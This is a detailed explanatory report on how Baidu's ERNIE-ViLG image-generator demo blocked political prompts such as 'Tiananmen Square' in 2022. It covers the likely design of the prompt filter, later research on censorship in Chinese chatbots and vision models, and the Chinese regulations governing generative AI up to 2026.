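# Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG image generator and its blocking of political prompts in 2022

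## The model, the tests and the prompts that were blocked

ERNIE-ViLG is a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Its developer, Baidu, runs China's largest search engine and develops a family of AI models called ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese). In August 2022, Baidu put a free demo of ERNIE-ViLG on the web. The demo returned an error message instead of a picture when people typed certain political terms, including "Tiananmen Square" and the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping. MIT Technology Review, an American magazine, reported the blocking in mid-September.

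### Image generators in the summer of 2022

A text-to-image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures which shapes, colours and styles tend to go with which words. It can then create a new picture from a description that nobody has illustrated before. The text a user types is called the prompt.

Three such systems got most of the attention outside China that summer. The American company OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2 in April and was admitting users in batches. Midjourney sold access to a generator of the same name. In August the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, so anyone could download the model and run it at home. The pictures had become good enough to compete with human work. That same month, Jason M. Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a Midjourney picture, as RADII's *Baidu's New AI Program Creates Stunning Art, But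 Concerns Abound* recounts.

All three worked mainly from English, which left an opening for a Chinese model. Zeyi Yang's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022), the MIT Technology Review article, describes ERNIE-ViLG's main advantage as its handling of Chinese prompts and of subjects specific to Chinese culture. A Chinese video creator gave several models the same prompts for historical figures, pop stars and dishes, and found ERNIE-ViLG more accurate than DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Anime fans in Japan also took it up, and Yang thinks this is probably because Baidu's training data held more anime. RADII reports that users in China typed in lines of classical poetry and that one of the developers gave prompting tips on the social platform Xiaohongshu. It also lists worries raised by the launch about copyright and artists' livelihoods, but does not mention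 political blocking among them.

### Two models under one name

According to press reports in September 2022, ERNIE-ViLG had 10 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and was trained on 145 million pairs of pictures and captions. Those figures describe the model that Baidu's researchers published nine months earlier in *ERNIE-ViLG* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2021). A second model, ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, followed in 2022 with a different design.

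The 2021 model is autoregressive. It treats a picture as a sequence of small coded pieces and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can also write captions for pictures. ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 is a diffusion model, like DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divided those steps into ten blocks and trained a separate network of 2.2 billion parameters for each. The ten networks and a shared text encoder of 1.3 billion parameters make up the advertised total of about 24 billion, but each step uses only one of the ten networks.

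| Model | Design | Parameters | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-ViLG (2021) | autoregressive | 10 billion | 145 million |
| ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 (2022) | diffusion | 24 billion | 170 million |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 3.5 billion (Yang) or 4.5 billion (Feng and colleagues) | 650 million |
| Stable Diffusion | diffusion | 890 million | 2.3 billion |

Baidu's first model was larger than its Western rivals but was trained on far fewer pictures. Its size did not guarantee better results. Feng and colleagues compare models on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real photographs in their overall statistics, where lower scores are better. The 2021 model scored 14.70, the smaller DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, and ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 scored 6.75. In October 2022, the same team ran a blind comparison on 300 prompts. The five raters tended to prefer ERNIE-ViLG 2.0's pictures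 to those of DALL-E 2 and, by a wider margin, to those of Stable Diffusion.

It is unclear which of the two versions the demo was running when journalists tested it. An early copy of the demo page on Hugging Face, the US-based platform that hosted it for international users, lists the model as "ERNIE-ViLG" and offers seven styles, such as watercolour and crayon. A later copy lists it as ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 and offers seventeen styles, including anime. The change log at Hugging Face (2022) dates the new label to 29 October, some six weeks after the press reports. This suggests that journalists tested the old model, but an undated RADII article that looks back on August already calls the product 2.0 and says it arrived "earlier this month". The label may have been updated later than the software. At least one user opened several threads in the Hugging Face discussion pages to ask whether the demo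 ran the full version or a smaller one.

The model version probably made little difference to the blocking. The wording of the error messages suggests that the system checked the user's text before either model would have started generating an image.

### From release to discovery

Baidu's software notes list the demo under 19 August 2022. Yang dates the release to late August, first on Baidu's platform and then on Hugging Face, where the change log shows developers were working on the page by 1 September. Both dates may be right if the software came out some days before most people noticed the web page.

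Users found the blocking quickly. One of the first was Badiucao, a Chinese-Australian political cartoonist who works under an alias and whose drawings often attack the Chinese government and its leaders. Some of his first prompts were subjects from his own drawings, and he told Yang he was deliberately testing whether censorship had reached image generators yet.

At that stage, a user who entered a blocked word in the Hugging Face demo saw the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again" (存在敏感词,请重新输入). Yang calls this a surprisingly honest admission. "Sensitive word" (敏感词) is the ordinary Chinese term for a word or phrase that an online platform blocks, so any Chinese internet user would have recognised the practice. By 12 September at the latest, Baidu had replaced the message with a notice that the input "doesn't meet relevant rules" and a request to change it and retry (输入内容不符合相关规则,请调整后再试!).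 Users could no longer tell from the message that a particular word had caused the failure, or what the rules were.

Nobody outside Baidu knows why the wording changed. The change came within a few weeks of the first complaints and just before the first major press report, so it could have been a reaction to publicity, but it could just as easily have been a routine software update.

Yang's article was out by 14 September, the date of Ars Technica's *China's most advanced AI image generator already blocks political content* (2022), which describes the site's own test in response to Yang's. The German technology site The Decoder also published an account, *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI*.

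### The prompts on record

The title of Yang's article refers to Tiananmen Square, in central Beijing. In the spring of 1989, students and other citizens occupied the square for weeks to demand political reform. On the night of 3 June the government sent in troops, who opened fire on civilians while advancing through the city. The Decoder puts the dead at "hundreds or thousands". The Chinese authorities have kept the subject out of public discussion ever since, and Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023) describes it as particularly sensitive and strictly censored.

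Tiananmen Square is also a major landmark, and a user may just want an ordinary picture of it, but the demo blocked its name. Yang infers that this was probably because of the association with 1989, and it is hard to think of another reason. Baidu had no problem with the surrounding architecture. One of the sample pictures Feng and colleagues chose to show off ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 has a teddy bear singing Beijing opera in front of the Hall of Supreme Harmony, in the Forbidden City just north of the square.

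The three articles together name thirteen prompts:

| Prompt | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | blocked | Yang |
| Mao Zedong | blocked | Yang |
| Robin Li (Li Yanhong), Baidu's founder and chief executive | blocked | Yang |
| "revolution" | blocked | Yang |
| "climb walls" | blocked | Yang |
| Tiananmen Square | blocked | Yang, The Decoder |
| "democracy" | allowed | Yang |
| "government" | allowed | Yang |
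| "democracy Middle East" | blocked | Yang |
| "British government" | blocked | Yang |
| "democracy in China" | blocked | Ars Technica |
| "Chinese flag" | blocked | Ars Technica, The Decoder |
| "China" | allowed | Ars Technica |

"Climb walls" is Chinese slang for getting past the state's blocks on foreign websites with a VPN, a service that reroutes a user's internet traffic. Baidu's block on the phrase could in principle also have stopped someone who wanted a picture of a rock climber.

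Whether a prompt was flattering or critical seems to have mattered little. The generator blocked flattering portraits of Xi Jinping as well as caricatures, and it also blocked the national flag, which no Chinese official could object to in itself. The rules seem to have excluded whole subjects, perhaps because whoever wrote them did not trust an image generator to treat a leader or a flag with respect. "Government" was allowed but "British government" was not, although Britain's government is hardly a protected subject in China. One possible explanation is a rule against pairing political words with place names, which would also fit "democracy in China", but two examples are too few to establish it.

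Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, holds no high state office, and a ban on pictures of him mainly protects him and the company. Yang notes that Chinese social media companies usually build their word lists from both government instructions and their own decisions, and the presence of Li's name suggests that Baidu did the same.

### How far the evidence reaches

The reports agree on the central finding that the demo blocked political words and returned a fixed message when it did so. Ars Technica confirmed this with prompts that do not appear in Yang's article. A screenshot shows the second of the two messages, as expected for a test made after 12 September.

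The Decoder's article is weaker evidence than a third test would be, because it attributes the discovery to "the first testers" and does not make clear whether its own staff tried any prompts in ERNIE-ViLG. Its examples of democracy and the flag are also the ones that Ars Technica had used. The article reports that prompts with the term "democracy" can trigger the block, which seems to contradict Yang unless it refers to longer prompts that contain the word.

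Little is documented beyond the central finding. The recorded prompts number a few dozen at most, including those that users tried on their own. Yang does not say how many words the magazine tried, or whether anyone entered the same word twice to check that the result was consistent. The testers picked words they expected to be blocked, so the list cannot show what share of ordinary requests the demo refused. None of the three articles gives a result for Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang, all obvious candidates for blocking.

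The tests may also have differed in language. Yang's test used Chinese words, but the demo page on Hugging Face also accepted other languages and translated them into Chinese before generating an image. If Ars Technica typed its phrases in English, the text that failed was a machine translation, and a different translation might conceivably have passed.

The demo also had ordinary technical faults, so a missing picture did not always mean censorship. Thread titles in the Hugging Face discussion pages include complaints about an exceeded limit on total visits, faulty request parameters and prompts that produced nothing. Only the specific refusal message distinguishes a blocked prompt from a broken page. Yang and Ars Technica both quote that message, so their results deserve more weight than unsupported reports that a prompt "did not work". The demo later stopped running, so nobody can now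 repeat the tests on it.

Baidu could answer most of these questions but has not. It declined to comment for Yang's article. By then it had published no list of blocked words and, unlike OpenAI, no policy on what users could ask its image generator for. Later that year, Feng and colleagues, nearly all of them Baidu employees, discussed the risks of ERNIE-ViLG 2.0. They wrote about malicious use and social bias in the training data but did not mention a prompt filter. Ars Technica could not tell whether the company had acted on its own initiative, to stay out of trouble, or in anticipation of a regulation that the government had proposed in January.

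## How the prompt filter worked, and other ways to censor a model

The ERNIE-ViLG demo on Hugging Face was a web page that sent each prompt to Baidu's servers, where the model ran, and displayed the pictures or refusal that came back. The demo's code is public, so most of a prompt's route is easy to follow. Baidu kept the list of sensitive words on its side, so outsiders can only infer the list's form from the prompts it blocked.

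### The route of a prompt

Suppose a user types "British government" in English and asks for an oil painting. The last version of the page's code on Hugging Face and a surviving copy of Baidu's client module, the small program that talks to the company's servers, give this sequence:

1. The page identifies the language. Because the text is not Chinese, a translation program turns it into Chinese, and the page displays a tip about this.
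2. The page hands the Chinese text and the chosen style to the client module.
3. The module sends both to Baidu's server, along with an access token.
4. The server returns either a task number or an error message.
5. If the module gets a task number, it waits about 30 seconds, then asks roughly once a second whether the pictures are ready, and downloads them when they are.
6. If the module gets an error message, it stops, and the page puts the message in a box labelled "Process status".

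The module contains fixed messages for technical faults such as a wrong parameter or a server timeout. Neither of the two refusal messages that users saw in 2022 is among them, so they must have come from the server. Baidu could therefore change the wording or the word list without editing the page, and the page's change log cannot be used to date the switch to the vaguer message in September.

A user on Hugging Face reports seeing one of the module's technical messages, "request parameter error" (请求参数错误), in the status box, and the discussion thread has the message in its title. The report is a small piece of evidence that errors reached users this way.

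The module sends prompts to an address that also includes the tag "from=paddlehub", named after Baidu's library of ready-made models. Baidu could use the tag to distinguish these requests from those made on its own website. It could therefore have applied different rules to them, though the code doesn't show whether it did.

### What the code leaves open

The journalists' prompts in September probably took the route above, but the undated copies of the code do not prove it. The module survives because a third party put a copy online, marked version 1.0.0 but undated, with extra lines to time each stage. The page also changed. An early file list for *ERNIE-ViLG* gives the size of its code as 6.5 kilobytes, compared with about 21 in the last version. Another version on Hugging Face shows six pictures instead of four and adds a menu for resolution, but sends prompts along the same path. A third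 party's copy on Hugging Face has the early list of seven styles and already includes the translation step.

The code can also handle a refusal that comes after the model has started work. The module checks for an error message when it submits the prompt and again each time it requests the pictures. If Baidu had rejected the finished picture, the user would have seen a message in the same box. A tester could have told the two cases apart by timing the refusals, since in this version of the module a refusal of the text could come back at once, but a refusal of the picture would take at least half a minute. Without such timings, the wording of the messages is still the best evidence that Baidu checked the text.

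### Single words, combinations or a classifier

The simplest text filter is a list of single words, which blocks any prompt containing one of them. Midjourney had something like this in 2022, when The Decoder got an error message that the word "Jinping" was banned.

In a more flexible filter, each rule is a set of strings, and the filter blocks a text if all the strings in at least one set occur anywhere in the text. A list of single words is the special case in which every set has one member.

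The third possibility is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to score how sensitive a whole text is. It blocks any text above a chosen score and needs no list.

Any of these could have blocked "Xi Jinping", "Mao Zedong" or "revolution". The informative results are for words that passed alone but were blocked in combination. "Government" passed, but "British government" did not. A single-word list could produce that only if it included "British", which would be an odd choice. The blocking of "democracy in China" is even harder to explain with a single-word list, because "democracy" and "China" both passed on their own. A list could include the whole phrase as one entry, but it would then also need an entry for "democracy Middle East".

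Combination rules easily explain all these cases, partly because someone could write rules to fit any set of results. A classifier would also explain them, since "British government" is more clearly about politics than "government", which could appear in many harmless sentences. The first refusal message, "Sensitive words found", suggests that the filter matched words, although a programmer might have attached the same message to a classifier.

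A handful of further prompts would have narrowed this down:

| Test prompt | List of single words | Combination rules | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "British" alone | blocked, if this word caused the refusal | passes | probably passes |
| "a British teapot in a government office" | blocked, for the same reason | blocked | probably passes |
| "French government" | passes, unless "French" is listed too | depends on whether the rules cover other countries | probably blocked, like "British government" |
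| a parliament in session, described without any listed word | passes | passes | possibly blocked |

The demo had broken down by July 2023, when a user, hullajump (2023), in *Hello*, asked for a repair and another replied "nope".

### How Baidu and other platforms write their rules

Better evidence comes from Baidu's other products. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied search censorship on eight platforms available in China, including Baidu's search engine, its question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, the social network Weibo and Microsoft's Bing. Most of the platforms do not admit to blocking a search, so an empty page might just mean that nothing matched. In *Missing Links*, Knockel, Kato and Dirks (2023) therefore built queries that should always return something. On Bing, for example, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text being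 tested. If that search returned nothing, the text had triggered a censorship rule.

They then kept halving the text, checking each time whether the rest still triggered the block, until only the responsible strings were left. To guard against glitches, they repeated the procedure twice more over about three hours.

Starting from 505,903 terms already known from other Chinese censorship lists, this method found 60,774 different blocking rules across the platforms. Many of the rules applied to combinations of terms. Baidu's search engine, for example, returned nothing for texts that contained "Canadian nationality", "Xi Jinping" and "eldest sister", a reference to rumours about Xi's family. It had an estimated 1,332 rules relating to Xi or his relatives that blocked all results. A later test on news articles found a rule for "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping", evidently added after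 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023.

The rules also explain some strange refusals. Weibo restricted searches for the English word "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana, and Bing restricted the name of the actress Xi Xue because it shares a character with Xi Jinping's. Some rules serve company interests. The shopping site Jingdong blocked "Dog East", a mocking play on its own name, a restriction similar to the image demo's block on Baidu's chief executive.

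According to Knockel and colleagues, companies generally compile their own lists, and any two tend to overlap little. But compiling a list is tedious, so firms often use whatever list is at hand, and developers have carried lists from one employer to the next. The ERNIE-ViLG team quite possibly borrowed a list written without images in mind.

The Citizen Lab team had not seen a classifier used for political censorship in real time. They thought the technique unsuitable because political sensitivities change from day to day and mistakes can have serious consequences. This makes it less likely that the 2022 demo used a classifier, though the team's experience was with other systems. Leaked documents suggest that the technique has since become more common. OECD's *Chinese AI Censorship Erases Tiananmen History* (2025), a machine-written summary of the leak, describes AI tools that flag a banana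 and four apples as an allusion to the "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989.

Combination rules are therefore the best guess for how ERNIE-ViLG's filter worked, but they don't fit the evidence perfectly. The search rules that Citizen Lab found on Baidu mostly cover particular accusations and events, and "British government" is bland by comparison. If a combination rule blocked it, Baidu had probably written broader rules for pictures than for search.

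The image demo seems to have been stricter than Baidu's search engine. In October 2022, a few weeks after the press reports, Citizen Lab tested 18,863 names of notable people on the search engine. Baidu restricted 219 of them in some way, but only two, Xi Jinping's daughter and a martial artist with political opinions, produced no results at all. For most of the others, the engine showed results only from approved sources, usually state media and government sites. The ERNIE-ViLG demo had no stock of approved pictures to show instead, so it refused the prompt.

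### Checking the answer as well as the question

A prompt filter can only catch what the user types, while an output filter checks the finished picture or text before the user sees it, so it can block a sensitive answer to an innocent question. The clearest measurements come from chat services. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the resulting 240 queries five times. By examining traffic between the browser and the server, they could see at which stage a block occurred.

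| Service | Developer | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | output (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | input (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | input (89%) |

The question "Who is the leader of China?" contains no forbidden name, but a correct answer does, which is why a company might want both kinds of filter. DeepSeek usually accepted the question and then withdrew its reply. Baidu-Chat often finished an answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes a word or two. Of Baidu-Chat's 504 blocks, one came at the input stage. Another 38 came right after the service announced what it would search for, which is much the same as blocking the input, because Baidu-Chat searches for the user's question.

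Input filters still behaved much like word lists in 2025. Every query that a service blocked at the input stage, or that Baidu-Chat blocked before searching, contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself. This fits what Citizen Lab had found in search, but it doesn't prove that the filters used word lists, because a classifier might also react to a short sensitive phrase. These blocks were also very consistent from run to run. Output blocks were much less consistent, since a chatbot words its answer differently each time. Of the 349 queries that triggered an output block, only 29 did so in all five runs.

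Repeating prompts would also have been a useful test for ERNIE-ViLG, because a word filter should stop the same prompt every time, whereas a filter on finished pictures would let some attempts through. There is no evidence that the demo had an output filter, though the module could have delivered refusals from one. Such a filter would have had to recognise Xi's face or the Tank Man in a new picture, which is harder than matching words but was feasible. Ablove and colleagues cite research from 2018 on automatic image filtering in the messaging app WeChat. In 2025 TechCrunch reported that Sand AI, a Chinese company whose tool turns still pictures into video, blocked politically sensitive images that users tried to upload.

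### Censorship through training

Developers can also change the model itself by removing material from its training data, training it to refuse, or training it to give the government's version of events. An audit from August 2026 is relevant to all three methods, although it covered models that describe pictures in words, whereas ERNIE-ViLG makes pictures from words. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models, none of them from Baidu, and two from elsewhere. They used 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Tibet and 1989, with prompts in Chinese and English. Including further tests with simplified images and with questions without a picture, they collected 21,708 answers, which two AI judges rated.

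A developer can also censor a model by removing material from its training data. A text-to-image model trained without photographs of the 1989 protests cannot draw them convincingly, whatever the prompt. It is unknown whether Baidu did this with ERNIE-ViLG, because the prompt filter kept anyone from seeing what the model would have drawn for "Tiananmen Square". Removal is also hard to do thoroughly and hard to detect. Ablove and colleagues consider training sets too large for anyone to clear them of all objectionable content. In the audit, about 85% of answers left out or, less often, misstated facts that a faithful description should have included. The non-Chinese models did slightly worse on this measure than the Chinese ones, so a gap in a model's knowledge is weak evidence of deliberate removal.

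A model can also be trained to refuse, without a separate filter. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that traced political refusals by the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its weights, the numbers that training produces. In their own tests, the models refused in 4% of all trials, but in 25% of trials where the prompt named the subject and included no picture. ERNIE-ViLG's refusals almost certainly didn't come from the model, because the demo used it to make pictures, and the refusal users saw was a fixed sentence that came with a server error.

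State-aligned framing is harder to notice, because the user gets an answer that presents the subject as the government does. One model in the audit described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade" conveying "grandeur and national pride". Another answer called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Such answers contain none of the usual words of refusal, so a program that searches for those words misses nearly all of them.

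Four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models show the two behaviours moving in opposite directions:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The rise in framing is large, but its cause is uncertain. The models differ in size and partly in design. Typical answers also grew about fourfold, from 203 characters to 806, and a longer answer has more room for an official phrase. Refusals rose again in the newest model. The measure is somewhat unreliable, since three human experts agreed only moderately on which answers counted as framing. The AI judges missed more than half the cases identified by a majority of the experts, so the true rates are probably higher.

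The language of the prompt affected the answers in every model. Prompts in Chinese produced framing in 16% of answers, compared with 6% for prompts in English, and the non-Chinese models showed the same pattern at lower rates. No Chinese regulator supervised the training of those models, but they may have picked up the official account from Chinese text on the web. Some of the framing would then be a by-product of censorship elsewhere rather than a decision by the developer.

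A 2023 test of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by the news agency AFP fits this pattern, though a single answer is weak evidence. Asked in English about Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, the chatbot credited her with "significant contributions to Taiwan's democratic development", Hong Kong Free Press reported. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not describe her that way.

Any framing by ERNIE-ViLG would appear in the pictures the demo did produce, for prompts such as "government" or "China". The reported tests covered which prompts passed, so they give no evidence on whether framing occurred.

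### When the weights are public

Baidu has since released image generators with open weights, including ERNIE-Image and a faster version, *ERNIE-Image-Turbo*. DiffSynth-Studio's *ERNIE Image*, a guide for a software toolkit, explains how to run the main model on a graphics card with as little as 3 gigabytes of memory. Prompts typed into a local copy do not go to Baidu, so a filter on the company's servers, like the one used in 2022, cannot block them. A website that hosts the model can add its own filters, but the limits in the downloaded model are mostly those that training put into the weights.

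This makes ERNIE-Image much easier to examine than its predecessor. Researchers can give it the same prompt hundreds of times and keep every picture, and Baidu cannot alter their copy during a test. Neither of the two large studies above covers it, because one tested chat services and the other tested models that describe pictures. The thirteen prompts reported in 2022 would be an obvious place to start. If the model drew Tiananmen Square badly, researchers would still have to try similarly famous landmarks before blaming censorship.

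## What Chinese rules required of Baidu in 2022 and since

When Baidu released its demo in August 2022, Chinese law already held internet companies responsible for the content on their services, and one regulation expressly covered generative algorithms. But no published rule listed words to block, and only a draft rule explicitly required companies to check prompts and generated pictures. That requirement took effect in January 2023, and a 2024 technical standard added numerical criteria for meeting it.

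### Company liability for content

Since 2000, Chinese regulations have required every provider of online information to watch for illegal content and stop it from spreading. Jufang Wang (2025), in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, explains how this duty grew into what officials call "primary responsibility" (主体责任), a principle found in all the relevant regulations since 2017. American platforms have broad immunity for what their users post, and European platforms keep their immunity if they remove illegal material once they know about it. Chinese platforms must monitor content in real time.

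Wang warns that "strict liability" is misleading as a label for the whole system. If a user's post defames someone, a Chinese platform that acts promptly on the victim's notice owes no damages, much as in Europe. A platform's liability to the state is stricter, especially for political content.

China's fines are modest compared with the European Union's, which can reach 6% of a platform's worldwide revenue. Regulators fined the social network Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, for a total of 14.3 million yuan (about $2.2 million), and Wang gives 500,000 yuan as the highest fine for breaking a content rule. But Chinese officials can also summon executives, have an app removed from the stores, suspend a service or, in an extreme case, revoke a company's licence. Companies seldom appeal. Baidu also ran a search engine, so it could have lost much more from trouble over a free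 image demo than it gained from offering one.

The banned categories are also vague. One is content "harming the honor or interests of the State", and an employee writing a filter cannot look up which pictures that covers. Wrongly refusing a prompt annoys one user, but the company may have to explain a wrongly allowed one to a regulator. Blocking any word that might lead to a banned picture is therefore safer for the company, and the rules of 2022 set no limit on how many harmless requests it could refuse.

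### The rules in force in September 2022

The most general ban was in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, has the wording that applied in 2022. Article 12 forbids anyone to use the internet to endanger "national security, national honor, and national interests", incite subversion or separatism, or spread false information that disrupts social order. It does not specify any events, people or words.

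The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of online content, added more detail in its *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which took effect in March 2020. They list eleven types of illegal content, including insults to "heroes and martyrs" and rumours that disturb social order, and nine types of merely "adverse" content, such as gossip and vulgarity. Platforms must not spread illegal content, and if they find any, they must act immediately, keep records and report it. Article 23 bars anyone from using "deep learning", the technique behind ERNIE-ViLG, for prohibited activities.

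These provisions did not clearly cover image generators. They put duties on producers, who make and release content, and on platforms, which transmit it. The demo made pictures at a user's request and showed them to that user, so Baidu could have argued that it was neither a producer nor a platform, though it might not have wanted to make that argument to its regulator.

The third set of rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), took effect on 1 March 2022, about half a year before the demo. Their definition of algorithmic recommendation includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms, a description that fits ERNIE-ViLG well. Article 9 requires providers to keep "feature databases" for identifying unlawful and harmful information, and a list of sensitive words is about the simplest such database. A company that refused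 to correct a violation of this article risked a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people also had to file details of their algorithms within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment.

Baidu's filter therefore had some basis in existing law, but none of these articles explicitly requires a company to check a user's request before generating anything.

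### The draft of January 2022 and the final version

That requirement was in the regulation that Yang mentions, which was still a proposal when the article came out. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) leaves the starting date blank in its last article. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Article 10 of the draft would have required providers to check both what users enter and what the system produces, by technical means or by hand.

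The Chinese central government published the final rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 10 kept the double check and added a duty to report illegal or "negative" information to the authorities. The draft's list of covered technologies included face generation and the enhancement and repair of images. The final version added "image generation" to the list, perhaps because text-to-image models had become popular in the meantime, although the draft's general definition was already broad enough to include them.

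Baidu's demo already did part of what the final rules demand, about four months before they took effect:

| Duty since January 2023 | Baidu's demo in September 2022 |
|---|---|
| Check what users enter | Yes, it refused certain prompts |
| Check what the system generates | No evidence of this |
| Maintain a pool of features for recognising illegal content | Probably, as a list of words or combinations |
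| Publish rules for the service | No published policy |
| Warn, restrict or suspend offending users | No reports of this |
| Provide a way to appeal | The refusal message only suggested changing the text |

The missing appeals and published rules concern users. A company preparing for the new regulation would have had reason to work on those too, but they were less urgent than preventing the generator from depicting Xi Jinping.

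### The measures of August 2023

By 2023 chatbots had become the main concern, and seven Chinese central government bodies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures cover text, images, audio and video. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. In a scholarly article on the measures, Zou and Zhang write that regulators are particularly concerned with the safety of information content.

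Under Article 9, a company that offers a generative service bears responsibility as a producer of online content, a point the 2020 provisions left open. The company can therefore no longer treat a generated picture as the user's own work.

The measures also require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it, and correct the problem with steps such as further training of the model. A filter that blocks the same picture next time may not be enough. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

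The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory or company may develop and use a model internally without following them. If a foreign service available in China breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would usually mean blocking it. The rules explicitly include providers that offer their services through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. They would therefore cover a demo built like the one on Hugging Face if Baidu offered it to the mainland public. It is less clear whether they cover a company that only publishes open weights for others to run.

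### From legal duties to test scores

A phrase like "harming the nation's image" is hard to test. In February 2024 a standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, gave companies a procedure in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), for use in the assessments that they submit when filing. A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, translated as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and in force since 1 November 2025. Both list the same 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement, and use the same main figures:

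| Tool | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | none |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000, updated monthly | at least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | at most 5% refused |

The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each of eight risks listed under socialist values and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a company has wide discretion over the other 7,500 of the 10,000 entries. In the 2024 document the total of 10,000 was only a recommendation, and a company could miss it and still pass, but the refusal rates were requirements.

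The limit on refusals is a new kind of requirement. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, geography and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot block everything to do with China. The model's answers must also not contain any of the 31 risks. This gives developers a reason to train models to repeat the official account, and it may have contributed to the rise in state-aligned framing in Alibaba's models.

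The 2024 document also called for measures such as suspension against users who entered three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day. Under that rule, a journalist testing one sensitive word after another might have lost access before finishing. The 2025 standard lets each company choose the number but requires it to announce the rule to users. It also explicitly requires the test questions to cover images, audio and video where a service generates them.

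Baidu helped draft both documents, together with Alibaba, Huawei, universities and state bodies, so some of the figures may reflect what large companies were already doing. It is unclear how strictly officials apply the two documents. A research centre at Georgetown University published an English translation of the 2025 standard with a note questioning whether the more demanding parts are enforceable in an industry that releases new models so quickly. State bodies also run their own tests. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* mentions a government research institute's benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts, some of them about political correctness.

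### "Tiananmen Square" under each stage

In September 2022, the published rules did not ban ordinary pictures of Tiananmen Square. They did not mention the 1989 killings either, but a regulator could have treated an image of the killings as a rumour or as harmful to the state's honour. Baidu blocked the square's name, though it could have blocked it only when it appeared with words such as "1989" or "tanks", or checked the finished pictures instead.

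From January 2023, providers had to check both the prompt and the generated image. This made it less risky to allow a prompt that said only "Tiananmen Square", because the image check should catch any tanks the user had not asked for. Providers could still legally block the name, which was easier.

Since August 2023, a provider that lets a picture of the crackdown through has been responsible for it as its producer. Once the provider discovers the picture, it must remove and report it, and take steps such as retraining to stop the model from producing another.

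Under the technical standard, a request for an ordinary view of Tiananmen Square seems to belong among the geography or history questions that a model should answer, and a request for the crackdown there among those it should refuse. If a tester draws 300 questions from each set, the model may wrongly refuse up to 15 and wrongly answer up to 15. But the company compiles the questions itself, so it could leave the square out of the set that should be answered, or include it and use one of the 15 permitted refusals. The standard therefore discourages, but does not prohibit, the kind of blanket block that Baidu used in 2022.

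### Changes up to 2026 and enforcement

The most senior of these rules, the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), now includes amendments adopted in October 2025 and in force since January 2026. The ban on harmful content moved from Article 12 to Article 13, but its substance did not change. A new Article 3 places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Article 20 now commits the state to supporting AI research, along with stronger risk monitoring and "security supervision", but adds no specific duty for image generators.

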